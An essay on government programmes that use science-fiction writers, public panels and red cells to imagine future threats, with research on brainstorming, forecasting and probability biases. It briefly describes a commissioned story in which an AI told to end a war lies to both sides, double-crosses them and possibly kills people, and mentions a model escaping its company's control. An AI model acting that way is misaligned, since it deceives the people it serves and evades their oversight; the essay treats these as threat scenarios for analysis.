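Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has published two collections. For the first, *Stories From Tomorrow*, it commissioned just two authors, P. W. Singer and August Cole, who had already written a novel about a robotic revolution. They interviewed specialists and used the research to write stories set within the next 20 years, each explaining one technology that might transform defence. The collection's introductory page, Singer and Cole's *Stories from the Future* (2023), states that the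 stories aren't predictions and that the Ministry of Defence doesn't endorse their views.

The second collection, *Creative Futures*, came out in February 2026 and looks as far as 2122. Several science-fiction authors worked on it with defence experts. Dstl's *Science fiction prepares military for complex and unpredictable future of technology* lists wars between autonomous machines and AI that makes life-and-death decisions among the collection's themes. The editor, Allen Stroud of Coventry University, wrote about six of the stories. In one of them, someone gives an AI system the task of ending a conflict between two countries. According to Coventry University's (2026) summary, the AI lies to both sides, double-crosses them and possibly murders people, until everyone is too frightened to go on fighting.

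This story is almost a usable threat scenario. It has actors, a sequence of events and a cause: the AI achieves the goal it was given by means its users would never have approved. AI researchers have long worried about this kind of failure, but the setting is less familiar. An official could ask practical questions about it, such as who would check what a mediating AI had told the other side.

SIGMA, an American group, offers advice instead of stories. Arlan Andrews, an environmental engineer and author, founded it in 1992 while he was a fellow in the White House science office. He thought panels at science-fiction conventions were discussing more realistic futures than government forecasters were. ASIS International's *The Future of Threat Predictions* reports that he first recruited nine other authors, choosing people with doctorates so that Washington would take them seriously. By 2008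 the group had 35 members, not all of whom had doctorates. They volunteered their time to the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon, NASA and intelligence agencies that Andrews could not name.

Members may not discuss their government work, but several spoke at a public conference that year. None of the threats in ASIS International's report of the conference involved AI. Greg Bear suggested that a lone individual might make a dangerous biological agent in a basement, which is close to the scenario that biosecurity panels now study with AI added. Michael Swanwick put the chance that someone could crash a space shuttle into a big city at 50-50. Nobody had done so when the shuttles stopped flying three years later. One miss is little evidence about Swanwick's judgement, but 50% was an extraordinarily high probability for such an event. Bear's idea was worth passing to an evaluator,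 and perhaps Swanwick's was too, but someone else should have estimated the probability.

Arizona State University's Threatcasting Lab has the most systematic procedure of these programmes, and its participants needn't be writers. Mixed groups of soldiers, officials, academics and people from industry start from experts' briefings and imagine a specific person in a specific place facing a threat about ten years from now. They then work backwards to list "gates", which are actions that could prevent or lessen the threat, and "flags", which are events outside their control that would show it approaching. The lab has used this procedure to imagine futures involving weaponised AI.

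Flags are much the same as indicators. A French or British team might write a better story, but an official who receives it still has to work out what to watch for. The Threatcasting groups work that out during the exercise. A government could easily combine the two approaches by giving a novelist's scenario to a mixed group and asking it for the gates and flags.

### Why ask writers?

Roussié and colleagues argue that the people who normally think about the future for an army are anchored to their own experience, and that many forecasting methods rely heavily on past events. They cite a historical study by Michel Goya, which found that most of the American army's projections since 1945 had failed. This shows that the usual methods are weak, but not that novelists would have done better, since nobody compared the two.

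Fiction is better suited to describing what an event would be like for the people in it. In a French scenario called "Chronicle of a Foretold Cultural Death", a soldier comes home from a battlefield where dead bodies and advertisements for a holiday paradise appeared together in her field of vision. Her account suggests that troops might become unable to function long before they ran out of ammunition, which is a more specific problem than the "information overload" a staff paper would probably have described. Stroud similarly argues that readers of a story about a climate incident in a coastal city will have thought about how people might behave, even if the incident happens somewhere else.

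Writers also tend to ask what a society would do with a technology. An engineer asked about identity chips might list ways of hacking them. "P-Nation" is about the people who would refuse a chip, where they would go and whom they would meet there. AI threats often raise similar social questions. For instance, an official might want to know what happens to a hospital when its staff stop believing any phone call, which depends more on people than on how good the voice cloning is.

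Fiction writers who have never learned military doctrine also don't have to make an effort to escape it. According to Worldcrunch, the French writers could put forward ideas that the army normally excludes on ethical grounds, including autonomous lethal weapons and augmented humans. An enemy might not share those scruples. France's Court of Auditors examined the ministry's work on the future between 2017 and 2024. According to Theatrum Belli's summary of the report, *Fonction anticipation stratégique et prospective des Armées*, the auditors found that ethical limits and unquestioned doctrines both narrow the ministry's thinking.

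However, writers' ideas partly overlap with those that officials and specialists already have. Richard Clarke took his worry about aircraft from Tom Clancy, and AI specialists read science fiction too.

### Film plots

Bruce Schneier, who mocked the Department of Homeland Security's hurricane paper, also called its sessions with science-fiction writers "embarrassing". When France announced its plans, he repeated his objections in *Science Fiction Writers Helping Imagine Future Threats* (2019). He argued that there are "zillions" of ways to attack a country, so planning for the ones that would make a good film protects almost nobody. He also argued that inventing more such plots makes people more afraid and leads them to overestimate the danger. Experiments can test whether vivid stories distort people's estimates. Schneier wanted people who know the science to stay in charge.

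He also rejected the idea that the 2001 attacks showed a failure of imagination, and instead blamed poor coordination at the FBI and the attackers' luck. Clancy's own work supports him. In *Debt of Honor*, a 1994 bestseller that millions of people had read by 2001, a pilot crashes a Boeing 747 into the Capitol during a presidential address.

Still, Schneier's objection is strongest against using a story as a plan. Officials who read about the floating raiders of "P-Nation" and buy boats to fight them have wasted their money. But the story could also help them notice that their forces have no rules for dealing with an enemy that has no territory, a lesson that would apply to many other enemies, including a group of AI agents spread across the world's data centres. Stroud says this is why he wanted stories that were "not locked into a specific set of circumstances". Officials could test any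 commissioned scenario by asking which preparations would still make sense if every detail of the plot were wrong.

At a Homeland Security conference in 2009, writers helped officials think differently about security in general, which Schneier considered a far better use of their talents than inventing attacks. The French arrangement also meets his condition about who should be in charge, since scientists and soldiers checked the writers' work. The drawback is that these reviewers worked for, or with, the organisation that the writers were supposed to unsettle.

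### The army to the rescue

In *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* (2025), Eric Sangar, a political scientist at Sciences Po Lille, offers a political criticism, concentrating on the story "Chronicle of a Foretold Cultural Death". People retreat into "safe spheres", closed virtual communities that each have their own version of reality. French society falls apart, and civilian institutions can do nothing about it. The army then dismantles the spheres and restores a single reality and a united nation.

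Sangar thinks the story tells the public that only soldiers can hold the country together. He calls this "exceptionalist militarism", in which armed forces justify more influence for themselves by claiming to be the only ones who can deal with a threat to the nation's existence. He considers it a sensitive message in France, where in 2021 a group of retired generals published an open letter warning of the collapse of civilisation. He also points out that the ministry promoted the stories widely. The first book of scenarios was a bestseller and major news outlets praised it, whereas comparable American and British projects mostly kept to internal audiences. (The two Dstl collections are public as well, though neither seems to have had anything like the same attention.)

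The plot has a more innocent explanation. The ministry asked for threats that matter to the armed forces, and every scenario had to include a military campaign and tactics, so writers who followed the brief would give soldiers something to do. The army doesn't always win, either. "Facing the Hydra" leaves the French forces with no answer to how they might beat an enemy that constantly replaces its losses. Jean-Baptiste Colas, an officer on the programme, told *Le Monde* that the writers' ideas should scare the army or even beat it. Sangar shows that the stories reached many people, but not that they changed anyone's opinion of the army.

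Yet the innocent explanation supports part of his argument. If the brief guarantees a military role, a government can't use the stories to judge whether soldiers are the right people to respond. This would be a serious fault in stories about AI. Suppose a company loses control of a model. The best chance of stopping it may lie with the company's engineers, a regulator, a cloud provider or a bank that freezes the account paying for the computers. A defence ministry's writers would probably pass over all of them and write about troops. A government can fix this by having several departments commission stories about the same threat, or by letting the writers decide who responds.

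### Who controls the brief?

Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, told the French writers to surprise and jostle the military and to scout paths "that we do not want to see". Roussié and colleagues say the writers had a free hand, but two participants describe closer supervision. In The Connexion's *French sci fi writers imagine future wars so the army can prepare*, Chiva says the blue team gave the work structure and suggested which ideas were good to develop. Worldcrunch quotes Xavier Mauméjean, one of the writers, as saying that they began with a real threat, which the army helped them make "even more plausible, more worrying".

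These accounts could be compatible. The writers may have been free to propose anything and then developed what the officers liked. But a sponsor that chooses among the ideas early may discard the ones it finds most uncomfortable, which are the ones it hired outsiders to produce. The ministry also selected the writers, decided what to classify and edited what it published, so outsiders can't tell which proposals it turned down.

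The sponsor needs some control because writers without military experience will make mistakes, and an officer who spots an impossible missile in the first paragraph may stop reading. A simple safeguard would be to record and date every idea the writers propose before officers see any of them, and to have someone outside the ministry review the rejected ones. The experts could then correct a scenario's facts without also deciding whether anyone should hear it. The British disclaimer also helps, because a ministry that has said it doesn't endorse a story has less reason to tone it down.

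### Has a plan or purchase changed?

No public source names a weapon that France bought, cancelled or redesigned because of a Red Team story. The ministry says only that the programme helped guide its work on innovation and anticipating future threats.

Roussié and colleagues come closer to a specific claim when they say that later developments confirmed how topical "P-Nation" was. They mention a ministry-commissioned report on climate change and the armed forces, published in January 2021, and a new energy strategy to make the forces less dependent on oil. But Parly had presented the strategy about four months before the report came out, before the writers unveiled "P-Nation" in December 2020. The report came out a month after the story, which is hardly enough time to commission and write one. More likely the writers had picked up a concern that the ministry already had.

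The best public evidence concerns ORION, a very large French military exercise first held in 2023. That year, the Ministère des Armées wrote that preparations for the 2026 edition drew on the Red Team's way of working to put the participating forces under realistic strain. If the ministry's description is accurate, the Red Team's method affected planning. However, the ministry doesn't say that any particular story went into the exercise or that the exercise turned out differently as a result.

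The Court of Auditors put the cost of the Red Team at €5.83 million and that of RADAR at €2.61 million. It found both useful for making people aware of improbable events, but said their impact was hard to measure and that the ministry should shift money towards research. The ministry's support for strategic research came to only €2 million in 2024, and it had started on eight of the 23 measures proposed the year before to revive such research.

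The auditors also criticized conventional methods. Some of the ministry's regular notes on new developments drew no response. Despite its output, the ministry failed to foresee the spread of small armed drones, the full-scale war in Ukraine and North Korea's part in it. So research papers may have no more effect than stories do. But they are cheaper to produce and easier to check, which is still a fair argument for funding them first.

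Evidence from the other programmes is thinner. SIGMA's members can't talk about their government work. Dstl and Coventry University describe what they hope will come of *Creative Futures*, which has been out for less than a year. Some successes and failures in all these countries may be secret.

Success would also be hard to recognise. Michaud (2025), in *The French army's Red Team program*, calls the stories "dysperformative", meaning that their writers want to provoke action that keeps them from coming true. If the ministry acts on a story and the threat never appears, the story looks like a bad prediction. Officials could instead measure whether the stories change readers' plans. Before a briefing, each planning team would write down the threats it is preparing for and how it would divide its budget. Half the teams would then read a story and half a plain memo with the same facts, and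 every team would record its threats and budget again. This would at least show whether a story changes plans more than the facts alone do.

### How well has fiction foreseen AI?

James Yu tried to find out which stories had come closest to the way AI developed. Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, published on 5 November, breaks that development down into 15 features in three groups. "Creation" covers how people built AI, for example by training it on large amounts of data and correcting it with human feedback. "Capabilities" includes language and uneven competence, and "deployment" covers how people use and sell the technology. Yu gave each story up to five points per feature, converted each group to a score out of ten and combined the three into an overall score. These are the top five:

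| Story | Creation | Capabilities | Deployment | Overall (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 6.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 65 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 62 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 61 |
| Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 61 |
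| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 60 |

Chiang's novella came first because it shows people teaching, maintaining and selling artificial creatures, and what happens when the company that made them collapses. Heinlein's computer learns humour from two people who sort its stored jokes by how funny they are. When they disagree, it tends to side with the newer judge. Developers now train AI models on human ratings, and the models sometimes learn to tell people what they want to hear.

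The ranking depends on how Yu weighted the groups. Weights of 40% for creation, 35% for capabilities and 25% for deployment reproduce all five overall scores. With equal weights, Hertling's novel would move from fifth to second among these five, and Liu's story would drop from second to joint last.

All five scored zero for research discovery, meaning AI that finds new scientific or mathematical results. Yu found no story from before 2017 that clearly described the transformer (the design behind today's language models) or the rapid move from popular chatbots to agents that make mathematical discoveries. This gap matters for threat assessment because a system that can make discoveries might also find a weapon or method of attack that no defender has considered.

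The scoring has a severe hindsight problem. Yu started from what had happened and then looked for matches in famous stories. An official in 1990 would have had no reason to pay more attention to Heinlein's jokes than to thousands of details in other books. The scene looks like a prediction only because developers later did something similar. Liu's story also came out three years after the transformer, which gave it an advantage over the rest. The scoring is also one person's informal work, and it has no feature for the harm that AI might do. ASIS International's article on SIGMA has the same hindsight problem in a cruder form. It defends science fiction by listing inventions that writers got right, from the atomic bomb to mobile phones, but doesn't list the ones they got wrong.

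Many people in the field would say that prediction is the wrong test. Reactor's *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future* calls the genre's record "abysmal" and notes that authors such as Ursula K. Le Guin never claimed to be predicting anything. Yu agrees with Le Guin. Their argument is a good defence of the novels, but a weaker defence of a programme that asks a government to prepare for what its writers imagine.

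A fairer test would choose the writers without knowing who had been right. A group at Arb Research did this with Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein. *The track record of futurists seems fine* explains that the three are famous for their entertaining fiction, not for accurate forecasts. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". However, the group scored their non-fiction predictions, so the result is better evidence of the writers' judgement than of their stories' accuracy.

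The French ministry could run a better test than either of these. It holds dated copies of everything the Red Team wrote, including the secret versions, and the scenarios cover a period starting in 2030. Independent judges could compare every scenario with what the ministry's planners were predicting at the time.

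## Which people and procedures produce scenarios that others miss?

Governments hire fiction writers and set up red cells because they expect them to think of things their own staff would miss. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by asking writers, specialists, a red cell and forecasters for scenarios about the same threat and comparing their lists. Green compared role-players with game theorists, and the Persuasion Tournament compared experts with superforecasters, but both measured accuracy on questions the organisers wrote.

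Novelty is fairly easy to measure. Several groups answer the same question, someone merges duplicate scenarios, and judges rate the combined list without knowing which group each scenario came from. A group's contribution is the number of worthwhile scenarios that only it listed.

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, asked specialists and laypeople what might follow from four AI products: a companion chatbot, a toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. Each participant worked alone on a "futures wheel", a diagram that starts with the product and traces three successive rounds of consequences. Without help from AI, 24 specialists came up with 7 to 17 distinct risks per product, and 24 laypeople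 came up with 14 to 20.

The experts' lists were no longer than the laypeople's. The laypeople's risks tended to be more emotional, and judges who didn't know each list's source rated the human lists low on novelty. Neither group raised any political or economic risks.

The researchers then showed seven senior specialists 85 risks that AI models had generated for three of the products, and asked what was missing. The specialists added 19. Some were political or economic, such as a grey market in lethal drugs, or local governments using the app to put pressure on vulnerable people. Another was that a child might tell the toy about abuse and no adult would hear of it. Several specialists said that starting from a list was easier than starting from nothing. But they were also more senior than the first group, whom the researchers had recruited through a survey website, so the list may not be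 why they found these risks.

### Write first, talk later

The advertising executive Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, Diehl and Stroebe (1987) reviewed 22 experiments that compared groups with the same number of people working separately, whose ideas were pooled and duplicates counted once. The pooled lists were longer in 18 experiments. The other four, all of which used groups of two, found no difference.

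In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, 48 German schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". When the boys expected the researchers to assess them individually, groups of four around a table produced 32 different ideas on average, while the pooled ideas of four boys working alone came to 84. The groups had 3 good ideas and the pooled individuals had 13, where a good idea was one with the top mark for either originality or feasibility and at least the second-best mark for the other.

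The ideas were equally original on average in both conditions. Pooling produced more good ideas because it produced more ideas overall.

Psychologists had offered three explanations for the gap. People in groups might coast on others' efforts, fear looking foolish, or lose ideas while waiting for their turn to speak. Coasting explained only a small part of the gap. When the boys expected the researchers to assess only the combined output, the pooled individuals produced 65 ideas instead of 84 and the groups produced 24 instead of 32, so most of the gap remained.

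Fear of judgement had a bigger effect on people working alone. In the second experiment, students who believed that judges were listening, or that other students would watch a recording, produced about 26 ideas per topic instead of 47. A government that tells its panel members that a committee will grade every scenario may make them more cautious. But fear did not explain why groups did worse than individuals, because a third experiment varied it for both and a large gap remained.

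The fourth experiment tested the effect of waiting to speak. Students sat in separate rooms, each with a panel of four lights showing who in their group of four was speaking. Some had to stay silent while anyone else's light was on, as people do in polite conversation.

| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing one another | 38 |
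| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing one another | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights on, speaking at any time | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

Taking turns roughly halved the number of ideas students produced, even when they couldn't hear one another. The difference between taking turns and speaking freely was statistically significant, even with only three groups of four in each condition. The ordinary groups talked for only 73% of the session, so lack of time wasn't the problem. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later proposed, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, that waiting to say an idea interrupts the thinking that would have led to the next one.

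A meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), also titled *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, confirmed that talking groups produce fewer and worse ideas than the same number of people working alone. The loss was greater in larger groups, when the experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down. A 20-person meeting chaired by a senior official, with someone taking minutes, meets nearly all of these conditions.

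A simple remedy is for each member of a red cell to list plots alone before the first meeting. The IDEA protocol already has experts estimate probabilities this way, and a red cell could do the same with plots.

These experiments asked for short suggestions, though, and a threat scenario needs actors and a chain of steps. The specialists in Brad Meltzer's group repaired his plots on the spot, which they could not have done by listing ideas alone. It seems sensible to collect ideas separately and then develop the best ones together. Pooling also can't do much for a panel whose members share a background, because it produces more of the same kinds of ideas without making each one more unusual.

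### When distance from the subject helps

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way of finding longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that would judge the entries, insisted that the answer had to come from astronomy. The winning method was an accurate clock built by John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire.

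*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examines 166 scientific problems that 26 companies posted through InnoCentive, a firm that runs prize contests. The problems went out to a network of up to 80,000 scientists, and more than 12,000 expressed interest. Judges assessed the entries without knowing who had sent them. Solvers were more likely to win the further they considered the problem to be from their own field. Women also did significantly better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to women's position outside the inner circle of science.

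Their explanation is that a problem can be hard because of how specialists picture it. A circle is awkward to describe with horizontal and vertical coordinates but easy with an angle and a radius. In one case they cite, a company had long failed to solve a chemical engineering problem until an outside physicist treated it as an electromagnetism problem.

This is probably the best evidence that outsiders are worth consulting, but the contests differed from threat assessment in ways that favoured outsiders.

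The companies posted problems that their own researchers had already failed to solve, so the specialists had already tried most of their usual approaches. The results don't imply that a physicist would beat a chemist on an ordinary chemistry problem. For threat assessment, this is a reason to bring in outsiders after the specialists have listed the threats they see, and to show the outsiders that list.

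The solvers also selected themselves. Thousands of people looked at the problems, and those who thought they had an answer submitted it. A ministry that invites ten clever people from unrelated fields gets outside perspectives but loses this self-selection, and ten is a small number when most outsiders have nothing to offer on any given problem.

Above all, each problem had a clear test of success. A company can check whether a chemical process works, and the longitude board could specify how many degrees of error it would accept. Jeppesen and Lakhani treat such criteria as essential to this way of solving problems. The question "How might AI cause a catastrophe?" has no such test, so a government that put it to 80,000 people would get a huge number of answers and have no easy way to identify the best ones.

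Answers to narrower questions can sometimes be tested directly. A government could build a copy of a bank's payment system and offer a prize to anyone who gets an AI agent to make a transfer that the controls should stop. Judges could then run each entry to check whether it works. An open contest suits this kind of question well, and it might attract people nobody would have thought to invite, such as an accountant or a magician.

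### What the public adds

Members of the public are another kind of outsider, who may know little about how AI works but a lot about the places where people use it. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked people in the European Union to write a story of about 300 words in which generative AI harms the news environment five years in the future. They analysed 119 stories: 35 from ordinary news consumers, 41 from people who had worked in journalism, marketing or creative writing, and 43 from people in information technology.

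The groups worried about different things. News consumers wrote more about harm to people's well-being, such as harassment with faked images. People who produced content for a living described many different ways journalism could get worse, and mostly technologists mentioned hacking. Every group wrote about job losses and fake news, which the press was already covering widely.

Unlike earlier expert assessments of AI's effects, the stories covered economic pressure on workers and the moral compromises it leads to. In one, a journalist called Alejandro has to choose between an AI tool he knows may be unreliable and his own slower research. Expert lists usually include deliberate disinformation, but in this story false news spreads because a tired journalist has a deadline. That is useful for an official to know, because action against foreign propagandists won't prevent this kind of false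 news.

The comparison with experts is loose, however, because no experts did the same exercise. The earlier assessments covered language models or image generators in general, while these participants wrote only about the news. Experts would also have given more detail if asked a narrower question. In addition, the researchers who designed the method decided which themes were new.

The public did not cover everything either. Experts regularly list the environmental harms of AI, but none of the 119 stories mentioned them. Kieslich and colleagues think this was partly because the instructions directed attention to the media.

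The same team asked Americans to write stories about personal chatbots for *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024). Of the 106 stories, 40 included harm to individuals and 26 included harm to society. The writers worried about what people would lose by relying on chatbots that worked, and about which activities ought to stay human, a theme that the study describes as missing from earlier assessments. Few worried about chatbots malfunctioning.

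The study also values the "long tail" of effects that only one or two people thought of. One participant expected chatbots to lead people to abandon religion, and another expected isolation to lower the birth rate. A single mention can't show whether an idea is an insight or a whim. The study sensibly proposes taking such ideas to people who would know more, for instance by asking religious groups how chatbots might affect their practices.

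Neither study asked about catastrophes. Someone who has worked in a hospital or a power station might well know of a weakness that no AI specialist has heard of, but that is a guess until somebody runs the exercise. *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) is a guidebook for policymakers who want to add public scenario-writing to assessments of systemic risk.

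Anyone who collects stories by survey will have to keep participants from using chatbots to write them. Otherwise officials get the chatbots' ideas, which may or may not be novel. The team disabled pasting in the European survey and still discarded 17 entries that looked machine-written or rushed. In the American survey, it contacted 16 people whose stories a detector had flagged, and 14 withdrew without arguing.

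### Surprising or plausible?

The scenarios depend on the instructions as well as the people. Kieslich and colleagues told their writers to be creative but believable and plausible, and offered a bonus for the stories that best met those standards. France's Red Team also had to write plausible scenarios. Organisers ask for plausibility to keep out nonsense while leaving room for events that are unlikely but possible.

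People may not understand the word that way. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this on 264 people with university degrees. Participants studied diagrams of the forces affecting Covid-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, then gave a high and a low value for a date up to a year after the baseline figures. The researchers asked a third of them for "probable" values, a third for "plausible" values and a third for "surprising" values.

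The median house price at the start was about £264,000. The gap between the high and low values averaged roughly £76,000 for people asked for probable values, £91,000 for plausible values and £193,000 for surprising values. For Covid-19 deaths, people asked for surprising values again gave significantly wider ranges, and the ranges for probable and plausible values did not differ significantly. Making the diagrams more complicated had no reliable effect.

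Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that asking people what is "plausible" does little to stretch their thinking beyond what is "probable", because they judge plausibility by how well something fits past events. This challenges a standard scenario-planning method, which asks for extreme yet plausible outcomes on the assumption that doing so frees people from thinking about probability.

The participants weren't specialists, and they gave numbers rather than inventing stories. The researchers measured how wide the ranges were, not whether they were any good. Someone told to be surprising can add a zero, and a few people evidently did something like that, since the "surprising" estimates of deaths varied enormously.

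One reasonable way to handle the tension is to ask for surprising scenarios first and have evaluators judge plausibility afterward. It then matters whether they ask if anything similar has happened before or ask which step in the story couldn't happen. Some of Fröhling and colleagues' senior specialists used the second test. One rejected the claim that griefbots would make social cohesion collapse, because the story didn't show how this would happen. A writer can answer this objection by supplying the missing step, which isn't possible when the objection is that an event has no precedent.

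### How many scenarios are still missing?

A government can judge roughly when to stop asking panels for scenarios by how much their lists overlap. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a large share of the second catch is marked, the first catch must have contained a large share of the fish in the lake.

Take two invented panels working separately on AI threats. Panel A lists 40 scenarios, panel B lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Together they have found

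$$40+30-12=58$$

different scenarios. Panel A had already found 12 of panel B's 30, or 40%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the scenarios there are, then A has found about 40% of the total, and the total is

$$\frac{40\times 30}{12}=100$$

About 42 scenarios are still on nobody's list. The estimated total is sensitive to the overlap, and would be 150 with 8 shared scenarios or 75 with 16.

The method, known as capture-recapture, assumes that the panels work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to think of. Real panels violate the second assumption badly. Suppose there are really 200 scenarios, of which 50 are familiar from films and the news and 150 are obscure. Panel A thinks of 30 familiar ones and 10 obscure ones, and panel B of 20 and 10. By chance alone they should share about

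$$\frac{30\times 20}{50}+\frac{10\times 10}{150}\approx 12.7$$

scenarios, nearly all of them familiar. Officials would see lists of 40 and 30 with 12 or 13 in common, just as before, and would again estimate a total of about 100. But some 142 scenarios would be missing instead of 42. Panels that think alike find the same things, and the formula treats their agreement as a sign that there is little left to find.

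The group of familiar scenarios is probably large for AI. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none on technical courses, and asked them to imagine a very bad future involving AI and robots, however unlikely. Many drew on *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and about a third used a film as shorthand, expecting the interviewer to know the story. Yet 45 of the 60 said they didn't like science fiction. Two panels of such people would produce many of the same robot-uprising scenarios, even if they had never met.

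A source that has stopped producing new ideas can still have missed some risks. Fröhling and colleagues ran their AI models 30 times on each product and found few new ideas after about the twentieth run. Seven specialists still added 19 risks to the list they saw, although other runs may have contained a few of those.

Panels with very different backgrounds push the estimate the other way. If panel A were all virologists and panel B all bankers, they might share only three scenarios, and the formula would give 400. The estimate also depends on how finely the organisers divide scenarios. The lists will overlap a great deal if they count every attack with a virus as one scenario, but very little if they separate attacks by pathogen, target and motive. The organisers should set the rule before comparing the lists, and give the matching to someone who doesn't know which panel wrote which scenarios.

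A third panel can check this estimate, and its members should be as unlike the first two panels as possible. If the first two panels have found 58 of 100 scenarios, a new panel that lists 20 should repeat about 12 of them and add about 8. If 15 of the 20 are new and hold up under evaluation, the first two panels probably searched the same limited range of scenarios.

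## Do vivid scenarios distort judgement?

A well-told threat scenario is hard to judge fairly because details make it easier to picture and so easier to believe. But every added detail is also one more thing that has to happen, so it can only lower the chance that the whole scenario comes true.

### The conjunction fallacy

Two events together can't be more likely than either of them alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

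The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an invented woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

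The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" on another group. Still, 57% rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. In a similar test about patients' symptoms, doctors made the error 91% of the time despite their expertise.

The most important result for threat assessment comes from a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the chance that both the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.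 Adding an invasion should have lowered the estimate, but the estimate was more than three times as high.

Tversky and Kahneman think that an easier question influenced the second group. It is natural to ask how likely a break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and the high answer pulls up the estimate for both events. Suppose the chance of an invasion was 1%, the chance of a break after an invasion was 30%, and the chance of a break without one was 0.1%. The story then has a probability of

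$$0.01\times 30\%=0.3\%$$

and a break by any route has a probability of

$$0.3\%+0.99\times 0.1\%\approx 0.4\%$$

The second figure has to be larger because it includes the first.

The experiment doesn't show which group's estimate was further from the truth. The analysts who were asked only about the break may have underestimated its probability because they hadn't thought of Poland. If so, reading the scenario would have alerted them to a cause they had missed, and they would have been right to raise their estimate. An official who thinks a detailed scenario is 0.5% likely has to give its outcome a probability of at least 0.5% or lower their estimate for the scenario.

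Motives have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a smuggler under police investigation. They asked one group how likely it was that he had killed an employee for any reason, and another group how likely it was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police. The second group gave the higher probability. A threat scenario that explains why the attacker acts will therefore tend to seem more likely than one that leaves the motive open.

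Long chains of events are the hardest to judge by feel. Imagine that a criminal gang gets hold of a capable AI model, the model finds an unknown software flaw, the gang uses it to enter a power company's network, it reaches the control system, nobody notices, the power goes out, and the outage lasts a week. If each of these seven steps has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of

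$$0.8^7\approx 0.21$$

A story can be unlikely even when every step in it is likely. If it has seven steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has about a 21% chance of coming true. Adding an eighth step at 80% lowers that to about 17%, even if the new step explains how the others fit together.

### Several stories at once

Writing more scenarios can make probability estimates worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored political experts' forecasts for about two decades, found that after scenario exercises, experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, calls this the danger of open-mindedness in its summary of Tetlock's 2005 book.

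That is awkward, because open-minded experts were otherwise the better forecasters. Tetlock called them foxes, and called experts committed to one big theory hedgehogs. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that foxes surprised by an event changed their minds by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. A government that picks people for their willingness to consider other possibilities may be picking the people most affected by a set of good stories.

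Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an official is asked what would cause a future AI-related blackout and answers 40% criminals, 30% a hostile state, 20% a technical error and 10% a rogue AI. After reading a vivid story about each, the official says 45%, 40%, 30% and 20%, a total of 135%. Dividing by 1.35 gives roughly 33%, 30%, 22% and 15%. The rogue AI's share has risen by half, although the official has learned nothing new about rogue AIs.

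### A scenario need not be a forecast

None of this is a reason to stop writing scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

A scenario can expose a weak point no matter how unlikely its plot is. Richard Clarke's exercise, in which terrorists stole a Learjet, exposed a gap in the air defences that would have been worth closing even if no such theft ever happened.

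Many different paths can also lead to the same harm. If there are ten independent ways for an attacker to black out a city, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

Real paths overlap, so the true figure would be below 40%, but still well above 5%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to rate an outcome with one likely-looking sequence of steps above an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. So an official who has read one gripping story may overestimate the chance of that attack and underestimate the chance of a blackout. Spare transformers would help with most of the ten paths, compared with only one for a defence built around the story.

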